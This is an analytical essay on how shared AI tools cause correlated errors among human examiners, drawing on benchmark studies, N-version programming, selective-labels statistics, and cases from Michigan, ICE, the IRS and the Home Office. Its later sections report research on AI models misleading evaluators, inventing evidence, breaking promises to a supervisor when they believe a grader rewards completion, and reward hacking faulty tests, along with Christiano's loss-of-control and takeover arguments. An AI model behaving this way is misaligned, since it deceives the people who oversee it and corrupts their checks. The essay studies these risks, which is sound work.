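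Their main concern is difficulty. If some questions are hard for every model, the models will fail together even if they have nothing else in common, just as examiners who never speak to each other can all miss a well-hidden violation. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, in which

probability of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a measures how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The method assumes that models answer independently once ability and difficulty are fixed, and it treats any remaining agreement as a sign of monoculture. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared with this method, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

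The method treats every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong answer that most models choose counts as a difficult item and not as evidence that the models are alike. This is questionable, since models may choose the same wrong answer because they all learned from similar text. Goel and colleagues had also looked at difficulty, and found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

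Jo and colleagues' second experiment supports that doubt. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. They tended to fail on the same questions, so the method classified those questions as hard. The similarity appeared when the researchers added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions. If every model on the market had the same blind spot, this kind of comparison could not reveal it. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of developers, some similarity remained after the researchers allowed for question difficulty. The models fell into clusters that matched their developers and model families better than the subjects they were good at.

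The plant with the hidden violation passes inspection whether the tools are alike or the violation is hard to find, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If the tools are alike, a different kind of tool could help. If the records contain too little evidence for any tool to find the violation, the agency needs better evidence, perhaps from a longer visit.

The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in a comparison got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Some of this agreement arose from flaws in the test. When several tools contradict a recorded finding, the agency should recheck the finding before concluding that the tools share an error.

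### Separately written programs and deliberately different ones

Software engineers have faced this problem for decades. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of them give. The method was expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

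N-version programming should help most when the programs fail independently, but the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programmers worked at two universities. Separate institutions therefore did not prevent shared failures. According to a University of Washington course slide, the benefit of extra versions may be additive but not multiplicative.

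Earlier theory described teams that wrote programs separately but could choose their own methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) studied teams required to use different methods and reached a more hopeful result, showing that programs written in different ways are likely to behave differently.

An example shows how this can do even better than independence. Suppose that half of all violations show up in written complaints and half in laboratory figures. A tool designed to read text misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, or 10% overall. If an agency buys two such tools from different suppliers, and their misses are otherwise unrelated, the share of violations that both miss is

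0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18² = 1.64%

This is worse than the 1% that independent tools would miss. Now suppose the second tool is a statistical program for laboratory figures, with the opposite weakness. It also misses 10% overall, but the share that both tools miss is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36%

One text tool and the statistical program together miss less than a quarter of what the two text tools miss together, although all three are equally accurate. An agency would therefore gain more from adding a tool that works differently than from adding another company's version of the same tool.

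Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide different methods among programs in certain systems where only one program has to succeed, such as a review process in which any layer can catch a violation. For systems that need two programs out of three to be right, any simple rule they found depended on conditions that nobody can verify in practice. An agency that takes a majority vote of three tools therefore has less theory to guide it than one that investigates whenever any tool flags a problem, though the second agency will have more false alarms.

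Either agency should test whether its tools fail on different cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software on which lives depend, because the failure rates are too low to measure. Inspection tools fail often enough to test, but the test needs many known violations. If two tools each miss 5% of violations independently, both will miss two or three out of 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, both will miss about seven. With only 100 known violations, the agency would probably see zero or one joint miss in either case.

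### Training tools to fail on different cases

A developer often has only one dataset from which to train several tools. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train them so that they rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why a tool fails. Training can involve random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. If a model misjudges a case because of an unlucky run, retraining it with new random choices can fix the mistake. But if the data lack the information needed to judge the case, new runs will tend to repeat the error.

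They prove a guarantee for the first kind of failure. Let q be the chance that a single run misjudges a case, and assume it is below one half. Let r be a limit on how often the model's answer would change if the developer kept the same random choices but collected new data. Then, for at least a share 1 − √r of possible data sets, the chance that k runs all misjudge the case is at most

(2q + √r)^k

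If q is 5% and r is 1%, then for at least 90% of data sets, three runs all fail together at most 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model would fail together 5% of the time.

In the worst case, only more independent data helps with the second kind of failure. Suppose one plant in 1,000 uses an unusual process that needs its own safety rule. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such plant, and every model trained on that sample could then misjudge every such plant. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 records and 0.7% with 5,000. Hiring more suppliers to train on the same 1,000 records would leave the chance at 37%.

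When more data isn't available, training two models on separate halves of the existing data may help. Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier proof that the two models can both be wrong on the same case less often than a single model trained on all the data is wrong, even though each of the two may be less accurate. The proof assumes that some rule the models could learn would get every case right. Inspection records are often too messy for that assumption to hold, and the benefit then depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

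Tools from different suppliers are more likely to make the same errors if they share a base model, the general model that suppliers adapt to a particular job. Suppose that half of all base models lead to tools that misjudge a certain kind of complaint 30% of the time, and the other half lead to tools that never do. If three suppliers each choose a base model at random, all three tools will misjudge the same complaint of this kind about 0.3% of the time (0.15³). If all three adapt the same randomly chosen model, the figure is about four times as high, at 1.4% (0.5 × 0.3³), even if they work separately and use different data. Before an agency pays for a second tool, it should ask both suppliers which base model they use and compare the two tools' mistakes on cases where it already knows the answer.

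## Would an agency notice an error that all its examiners share?

Comparing tools on known cases works only if the agency has the right answers to those cases. Most of the answers are its own past findings, which contain the tool's mistakes if examiners deferred to it. An agency also gets less formal warnings when colleagues disagree, a bad outcome contradicts a finding, somebody appeals, or a figure changes for no obvious reason. Deference to a shared tool can weaken all of these warnings. As the three-layer example showed, examiners may agree more often, which can even look like an improvement.

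### Outcomes nobody sees

When a tool rates a plant as low risk, the agency learns that the rating was wrong only if an inspector visits anyway and finds a problem, such as rats. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a label is the true answer for a case. A judge's bail decision, for example, determines whether anyone can check it, because the court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases him.

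Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out what this means for anyone who evaluates a tool. An agency wants to know how often the tool is wrong over all cases, but it can calculate only

P(tool is wrong | somebody observed the outcome)

The two can differ however much data the agency collects, because the cases that would reveal the difference never enter the data.

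Suppose a tool rates 200 of 1,000 plants as high risk, and the agency inspects only those. It finds violations at 120 of them and none at the other 80. If 80 of the plants rated low risk also have violations, the tool has missed 40% of the plants with violations, but the agency's records show only the 80 false alarms and none of the misses. Managers who fix the mistakes they can see will make the tool flag fewer plants, and it will then miss more violations.

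The agency learns of some outcomes anyway, for example when people fall ill or a manufacturer recalls a product. But such events are rare, and someone has to connect them with a rating from months earlier. Some errors, such as missed tax underpayments, don't cause events like these.

An inspection can produce a false label, which is worse than a missing one. This happens if the inspector trusts a summary that omits a complaint and records "no violation". The agency can tell from a database which plants nobody visited, but not which findings are wrong.

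### Why it helps when examiners differ

Researchers can partly work around missing outcomes, but the method relies on differences between decision-makers. Courts often assign defendants to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in a method called contraction, which starts with the most lenient judge because she has released the most people, so the court knows the most outcomes for her defendants.

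The same idea would work for complaints to an inspection agency. Suppose two supervisors each receive 100 similar complaints at random and decide which to investigate. The first opens 60 cases and finds 24 violations, while the second opens 40 and finds 18. To test whether a new risk model would choose better than the second supervisor, the agency takes the first supervisor's 60 cases and drops the 20 that the model rates safest. If the remaining 40 contain 22 violations, the model would have found four more than the second supervisor with the same number of investigations.

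The supervisors' differences can also tell the agency about cases that neither of them would open. Chen and colleagues treat the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but has no connection with the truth of the case. For two supervisors, their formula becomes

share of complaints with a violation = difference in violations found / difference in cases opened

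= (0.24 − 0.18) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.30

The agency can therefore estimate that 30 in every 100 complaints involve a violation, although neither supervisor found more than 24. The estimate assumes that an investigation finds any violation there is, and that the extra cases the first supervisor opens are, on average, as likely to involve a violation as complaints in general. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong, and derive a range of possible answers for cases where they fail.

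If both supervisors follow the same tool, they open the same kinds of case. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and contraction has no extra outcomes to use. Partial deference is nearly as bad. At a follow rate of 90%, the supervisors use their own judgement on only a tenth of the complaints, so the 20-point difference between them shrinks to 2 points. The estimate's precision depends on that difference, so the agency would need about 100 times as many complaints to get an equally precise estimate.

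Statisticians are still working on the problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for certain measures of error that hold even if decision-makers see information missing from the records. Deriving exact values requires further assumptions, including that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. If every examiner follows the same tool, the cases it rates as safest lose that chance. D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that people hope to improve.

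One remedy for missing outcomes could backfire. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in the missing answers where experts consistently make the same decision. For example, if all of them would screen out a certain kind of call, an analyst can treat such calls as harmless. The researchers recommend that algorithms learn from this consistency only when it seems to come from expertise, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) includes simulations of experts who share a bias. Examiners who follow one tool would be extremely consistent, and an analyst who didn't know about the tool could easily mistake its output for their expertise. The analyst would then record the tool's systematic errors as correct answers.

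### One-sided appeals

Appeals can expose false charges but not undeserved passes. A company's customers might object if they knew of such a pass, but they rarely see the inspection file.

Asylum decisions at the UK Home Office show how errors can escape notice when nobody has a reason to appeal. A refused claimant can go to a tribunal, but nobody appeals against a mistaken grant. In 2025 a Home Office team sampled 47 grants and judged that 37 were probably wrong because they had too little evidence behind them. John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, warns in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that this was one limited exercise, and he doesn't attribute the result to AI. Appeals would not have revealed this weakness, which staff found by taking a sample.

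An agency learns little from even a successful appeal if the people who made the decision never hear the result. Tuckett found that after the Home Office moved to a new casework system, it could no longer give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes, though some units found local workarounds. If an AI tool had caused the same mistake in many refusals, tribunals could have corrected those refusals one by one while the units kept repeating the mistake.

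### Findings that become training data

An error can also carry over into the next version of the tool if a developer trains or tests that version on the agency's findings. Suppose 1,000 plants have a kind of violation that the tool never detects. As in the three-layer example, examiners follow the tool 90% of the time and otherwise catch 80% of violations. They will record a violation at 80 plants (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8) and wrongly record "no violation" at the other 920.

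A developer who treats these findings as correct will count 80 mistakes by the tool instead of 1,000. A new version trained on the findings will learn that such plants are usually clean. A rival tool that correctly flags all 1,000 will seem to raise 920 false alarms, so the agency may reject it as unreliable.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they treat past diagnoses as the correct answers, or labels. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, biases in the labels are "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", and uncovering them may take a carefully planned experiment.

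Drift is hard to notice for a similar reason. When a shared tool grows more lenient over the years, everyone who defers to it changes together, so comparisons between inspectors or regional offices look the same as before. A single inspector who grew more lenient would gradually stand out from her colleagues. The agency's overall violation rate might fall from 12% of visits to 10%, but it would also fall if the industry had improved. A sudden change on a known date, such as the arrival of a new model, is easier to detect if someone keeps the figures from before and after.

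### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency let software make some decisions alone and involved staff in others, so the two can be compared. Its system, MiDAS, looked for fraudulent claims. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and judged cases from as far back as 2007.

Northern Express describes how one woman became a suspect. She worked part-time while claiming benefits, and her employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned in each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

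The following figures come from later reviews. The first row is from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The second is from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). At that point, the agency had reviewed about half of the 28,000 cases of this kind.

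| Who handled the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Findings overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

Findings were much more reliable when staff had some part in them, but the table doesn't show how many of the software's errors staff caught, because it omits the accusations they dismissed. Suppose MiDAS was equally inaccurate in both groups, so that about 93.5 of every 100 people it flagged were innocent. If staff confirmed all 6.5 correct flags, their 47.5% error rate means they also confirmed about 5.9 wrong ones, and so caught 94% of the wrong flags. But if MiDAS was more accurate on the cases that went to staff, they may have caught none.

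Most of the errors that staff let through had the same cause. In 72% of the reversals, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Averaging can make someone who worked for only part of the quarter appear to have earned money in every week of it, including weeks of unemployment. Human involvement did not stop this systematic error from producing thousands of false accusations.

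In August 2015, state officials were still crediting MiDAS with saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). By then, a growing number of critics, including a University of Michigan law professor, were saying that it accused innocent people. The agency stopped the fully automated decisions that month.

Appeals provided the first strong evidence of how large the problem was. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state auditor's review in February 2016 found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. That figure alone might have exaggerated the problem, since innocent people are more likely to appeal, but the agency's later review of the files gave almost the same result. The agency did that review after federal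 officials raised concerns, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database.

The warning might have come sooner if more people had been able to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, which kept them from appealing in time. The agency finished its review in August 2017 and was by then refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and they waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

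These reviews covered only people whom MiDAS had accused. They don't show how much real fraud it missed.

### A changed detention tool

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when they decide whether to detain someone. They enter answers to dozens of questions, and the program gives a recommendation, which they can override. According to the court's opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the program could originally make four recommendations: release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The complaint in that case says ICE removed release on bond in 2015. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, ICE also removed release without bond on 5 June 2017, so the program could then recommend only detention or referral.

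ICE made this change deliberately, but it still shows how quickly outsiders notice when a tool starts to push all decisions in one direction. The change became public in 2018 through a news report, which is quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. An ICE spokesman had confirmed the change to the reporter and pointed out that staff could override the tool. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue for the detention records. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, these showed that ICE's New York office had almost stopped releasing people from 2017 onwards. The tool's method remained secret until Evans and Koulish (2020) published it in *Manipulating Risk*, about eight years after ICE began using the tool.

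*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* presents evidence that officers began to depart from the tool in February 2017, four months before its recommendations changed, so deference to the new recommendations may not explain why officers became stricter. *The Human Factor*, an analysis of 1.4 million earlier cases, concludes that officers' preferences explain changes to the tool between 2012 and 2016. Officers in this agency seem to have influenced the tool at least as much as it influenced them.

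The order of events also shows that a measure of agreement can be misleading. An officer who detained someone against a release recommendation in May 2017 was disagreeing with the tool. If she detained a similar person in July, after ICE had removed that recommendation, she was agreeing with the tool or deciding a case it had referred. The number of disagreements would have fallen even though her behaviour had not changed.

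An error can last long after it is discovered if managers don't regard it as an error, and ICE's practice did continue after its discovery. A court ordered ICE to change how it made custody decisions in New York, but in December 2020 NYCLU (2020) told the court that ICE was still using the tool with its 2017 modifications. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), lawyers stated in a later filing that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%.

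### Unequal tax audits

The racial disparity in US tax audits went unnoticed for a simpler reason. The tax agency had no record of taxpayers' race. A Black taxpayer could dispute the result of her own audit, but she had no way of knowing that other Black taxpayers were audited unusually often. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for the low-income tax credit and received 43% of the audits of such claims. Their audit rate was therefore about 2.8 times that of other claimants.

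Researchers made the disparity public in 2023, at least 13 years after it began, and needed information from outside the agency's usual audit results to do so. Deference by individual examiners probably contributed little to the disparity, because software largely selected which of these claims to audit.

The IRS could not have found the problem by checking whether its audits succeeded. Its software looked for people who had claimed too much credit, so every audit that found one seemed to confirm that the software worked. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that software designed to detect all unpaid tax would uncover more noncompliance from the same number of audits of these claimants. That software would give more weight to business income and less to whether claimants' children qualified, although each audit would cost more. The agency had therefore been auditing some groups too much while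 missing larger sums elsewhere.

### Asylum interview summaries

The closest parallel to an inspector who reads an AI summary is a Home Office asylum caseworker. Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers throughout the asylum system have had a tool that summarises them since April 2026, and another that searches policy on claimants' home countries since July 2025. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group, in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

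The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summary tool. Caseworkers who had summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than those who did not, and the quality of their decisions was about the same. The Home Office checked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. Like Snow's interviews with officials, these interviews could not reveal omissions that nobody had noticed.

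A more serious limitation of the pilot was that specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore provides no evidence of what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the minister, Alex Norris, answered with the pilot's 9% (*Asylum*, 2026).

After the rollout, the Home Office's specialists checked a sample of 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from official documents that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Specialists then rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original sample. If the sample was random, the 22% figure could be off by about 6 percentage points in either direction through chance alone, so even the low end, about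 16%, would be well above 9%.

The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the specialists used different tests. In the pilot, missing information was enough to rule out a summary. In the later checks, a summary failed if the specialist found it useless for getting an overview of the case or gave it a low score for factual consistency. Specialists also rated whether the summary omitted the most important facts, but a bad score on that question couldn't make it fail. A specialist might still call a summary with a large gap useless, but the later test is weakest on omissions, which are also the errors a caseworker is least likely to notice.

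A caseworker who finds a faulty summary can report it to a special inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The number of summaries is not public, but Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in that period. If each case had a summary, and 15% to 22% of the summaries were faulty, caseworkers received between 10,000 and 16,000 faulty summaries and reported fewer than one in 1,000. They may have noticed many more and relied on the transcript instead of reporting them. But managers who judged the tool by the inbox would have thought it made almost no errors.

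The government's main answer is that the summary does not replace the evidence. According to an official reply in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, caseworkers must read everything in the claimant's file before they decide, and quality checks assess whether they considered all the documents. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson made a similar point to the magazine WIRED and said that the department regularly monitors the tools and will publish new evaluations. If caseworkers do read every transcript carefully, they should correct most faulty summaries.

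Illingworth doubts this because the 23 minutes the tool saves come out of the time spent reading the transcript. But some of that saving could be harmless, since people read a long document faster when they already know what it is about. The Home Office could settle the question by checking whether faults in the summaries reappear in the decisions based on them. No published document reports such a check, and the monthly quality check covers the caseworker's use of the evidence but not the summary itself. So there is good evidence that many summaries were faulty, but none yet that they led to wrong decisions.

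The claimant would be the best person to notice an omission, because she knows what she said. But the Home Office doesn't tell claimants about the tool, and Open Rights Group notes that they can't see or correct the summaries.

A modest fall in the quality of decisions would also be hard to spot. Tuckett calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, while the department's own figure for the same period was 62%, and he couldn't reconcile the two. If a tool made an extra 5% of decisions unsatisfactory, the effect would be smaller than the gap between those figures. The Home Office may also be losing people who remember how to work without the tool. In the year or so to May 2025, decision-makers left at an annual rate of 42%. If that continued, only about a third of those employed before the rollout would remain after two years.

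A minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of the policy search tool had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The Home Office keeps a log of every question that caseworkers ask that tool, so investigators could still examine its past use. WIRED names GPT-4 as the model behind both tools, and OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. Investigators would have to check each model separately, because they could learn little about the new model's summaries by checking the old model's.

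### Who found the errors

| System | Problem began | Public learned of it | Who brought it to light | Evidence they used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | October 2013 | By August 2015 | Claimants, lawyers, the state auditor and federal officials | Appeal results and a second review of the files |
| ICE detention tool | June 2017 | 2018 | A reporter and civil liberties lawyers | ICE's confirmation and detention records released after a lawsuit |
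| US tax audits | 2010 or earlier | 2023 | Researchers with access to tax data | Estimates of race and random audits |
| Asylum summaries | April 2026 or earlier | October 2026 | Home Office specialists and Open Rights Group | 203 summaries checked by hand |

There is no sign that disagreement among examiners exposed any of these problems. The decisive evidence came from people who looked at something other than the routine findings, and in three of the four cases, outsiders had to press for it. The asylum summaries are a partial exception, because the Home Office's own specialists found the failures within four months of the rollout. An agency can notice a shared error quickly if it assigns people to look for one. Even then, the public learned the results only after a six-month campaign of parliamentary questions and information requests.

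The Michigan and tax cases largely involved full automation or selection by software, so they are weaker evidence about examiners who read a tool's output and then decide. The Michigan cases that involved staff are closer to that situation, and in those cases the same error in calculating wages passed human review thousands of times.

The four cases are also a biased sample, because people can study only the errors that someone has found. Michigan's system accused people, ICE's led towards detention, and the tax software sent audit letters, so the people affected knew that something had happened to them. None of the three mainly involves a tool that wrongly cleared wrongdoers, but that doesn't show such tools are rare. Suppose agencies have 50 shared errors that are too harsh and 50 that are too lenient, and outsiders eventually discover 60% of the harsh ones but only 4% of the lenient ones.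 The public record would then contain 30 harsh errors and two lenient ones, and readers would conclude that shared tools are nearly always too strict.

The average time to discovery has the same bias, because an error that began in 2010 and is still undiscovered has no discovery date to include. But the record also leaves out errors that staff notice in the first week and fix before anyone outside hears of them. Known scandals can therefore show that a shared error may last for years under ordinary supervision, but not what proportion of shared errors do.

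## Does it matter whether the skew is an accident or serves an aim?

Averaged wages caused most of the false fraud findings that Michigan's staff let through, and the choice of what to look for caused much of the disparity in US tax audits. ICE's officials changed their detention tool on purpose. The software had no aim of its own in any of these cases, but some researchers worry that future AI systems will have one. The cause matters to an agency that discovers a skew because it affects where the remaining errors lie and whether they stay there once the agency starts looking for them.

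A skew can come from biased data. It can also arise when the developer trains the tool towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the agency wants, such as how often examiners accept the output. Or the system can have an aim of its own, meaning that it keeps working towards some outcome and adjusts its behaviour when circumstances change. Such an aim doesn't require consciousness or malice.

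### Bias from data

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. A tool trained on old inspection files could similarly learn the habits of the office that wrote them instead of the signs of a violation.

A tool with an accidental skew makes the same errors whether or not anyone is checking. The agency will have fixed the errors its tests revealed, but those tests often use the same records as the training, so the remaining errors are probably in cases the agency doesn't check. Because they stay in the same kinds of cases, a fresh sample from an office that supplied no training data should expose them.

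### Training for acceptance

Suppose a supplier trains a summarising tool to avoid objections from examiners. In 1,000 summaries, the first version makes 50 false statements and 50 omissions. Examiners object to 80% of the false statements but only 10% of the omissions, so they raise 45 objections. After more training, the tool makes 10 false statements and 90 omissions, perhaps because shorter summaries contain less to dispute. Objections fall to 17, which looks to the supplier like a big improvement, although the tool still makes 100 errors.

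Training removes the errors that overseers object to and leaves the ones they miss, so the skew depends on what they check and can arise without anyone intending it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems doing safety research will have this problem even without a hidden objective. The researchers expect training on human approval to concentrate mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

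*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard method of training models on human approval. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The training made wrong answers more convincing without making the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found a related problem in data from 535 programmers. A system that used programmers' acceptance to decide which code suggestions to display could end up showing worse ones.

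Some skews of this kind are easy to spot. Cursor trained its coding assistant, Composer, on feedback from real use. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor caught this because it already tracked how often Composer made edits, and it changed the reward. Few agencies, by contrast, count the complaints that a summary leaves out.

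A tool can also learn to invent evidence without any intention to deceive. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. They gave the models a fixed list of evidence for each case and rewarded them almost entirely for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the models invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. Later versions were also worse than earlier ones at recognising the invented claims as false when asked about them. An agency that asked such a tool to check its own findings would therefore learn little. The researchers got a better balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for unacceptable ones.

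### The argument about loss of control

The worry that an AI system could skew findings for its own ends is part of a larger argument about people losing control of their institutions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out an influential version of that argument in *What failure looks like* (2019).

The first half of Christiano's argument depends only on proxies, the measurable stand-ins for what an institution wants. AI makes it easier to achieve the proxy, such as fewer reported crimes, than the real goal, such as fewer crimes. Christiano imagines law enforcement that eventually creates a false sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding information about its failures. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complex, this becomes too hard for people, and AI takes over that job too. There may never be a moment when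 everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second half is about systems with aims. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence would score well because doing good work helps it gain influence. Its scores would look the same as those of a system that simply did what its developers wanted. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. He sees some reason for hope because training changes systems gradually, so early attempts to gain influence might be too clumsy to score well.

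The skew from such a system would depend most on where people check. The system would have reason to be accurate in those places, and to change its behavior if people began checking elsewhere.

Christiano's worst case is a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failure puts other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, so these fail too, and frightened people make mistakes. Once society depends on automation too heavily to recover from such a failure, influence-seeking systems would have less to gain from behaving as intended. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which leaders discover that the institutions they nominally control no longer follow their orders.

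Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. In their view, states serve citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and labour, and because human officials use discretion and can refuse orders. These restraints weaken as AI replaces people, although each replacement may make sense on its own and public services may improve. Officials can also answer questions about their decisions, whereas AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without help from more AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as one of their assumptions.

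### Where shared deference comes in

Both accounts would be less worrying if every finding still depended on a separate human judgement. A corrupt official who wanted 200 inspectors to go easy on one company would have to persuade each of them. If each inspector independently had even a 2% chance of refusing and reporting the request, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

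If all 200 inspectors defer to the same tool, its skew affects every finding without anyone having to persuade each inspector separately. Because no inspector receives an improper request, none has occasion to use the discretion that Kulveit and colleagues value, even though they all formally still have it.

The skew could also be too slight for any one person to notice. If it changed one finding in 100, an inspector who made 50 visits a year would see a changed finding about once every two years, while an agency with 17,000 inspections a year would have 170. An accidental skew could be just as slight, which is one reason it is hard to tell from the findings alone whether a skew is accidental or serves an aim.

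A skewed food inspection tool would give an AI system control over very little. Shared deference matters more when the examiners are auditing other AI systems. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking systems to an immune system, and warns that if these efforts rely on AI, they are subject to the same pressures as the systems they are meant to restrain. Auditors who all defer to one AI tool would have this weakness. Even so, both scenarios require many institutions to depend on AI at once, and one agency's deference would be a small part of that.

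### Experiments with graders and teammates

Testing whether current systems pursue unintended aims is difficult because a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever scores well, as long as the scoring is right. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to tell the two apart by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work in training.

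Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four points in one training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader preferred one programming style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, preferred the opposite. They trained other copies on documents with the two preferences swapped. If a version's copies shifted towards the grader's supposed preference in both cases, that version was siding with the grader. Across 14 programming tests, later versions did this more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed much less over the run.

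The researchers used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

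The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would score well. An examination tool with this tendency might be reliable where the agency's checks reward correct findings and unreliable where they don't. But the trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that treats a good score as its goal from one that treats it as a means to something else, so it doesn't test for the influence-seeking that Christiano describes.

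*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how cheating spreads between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

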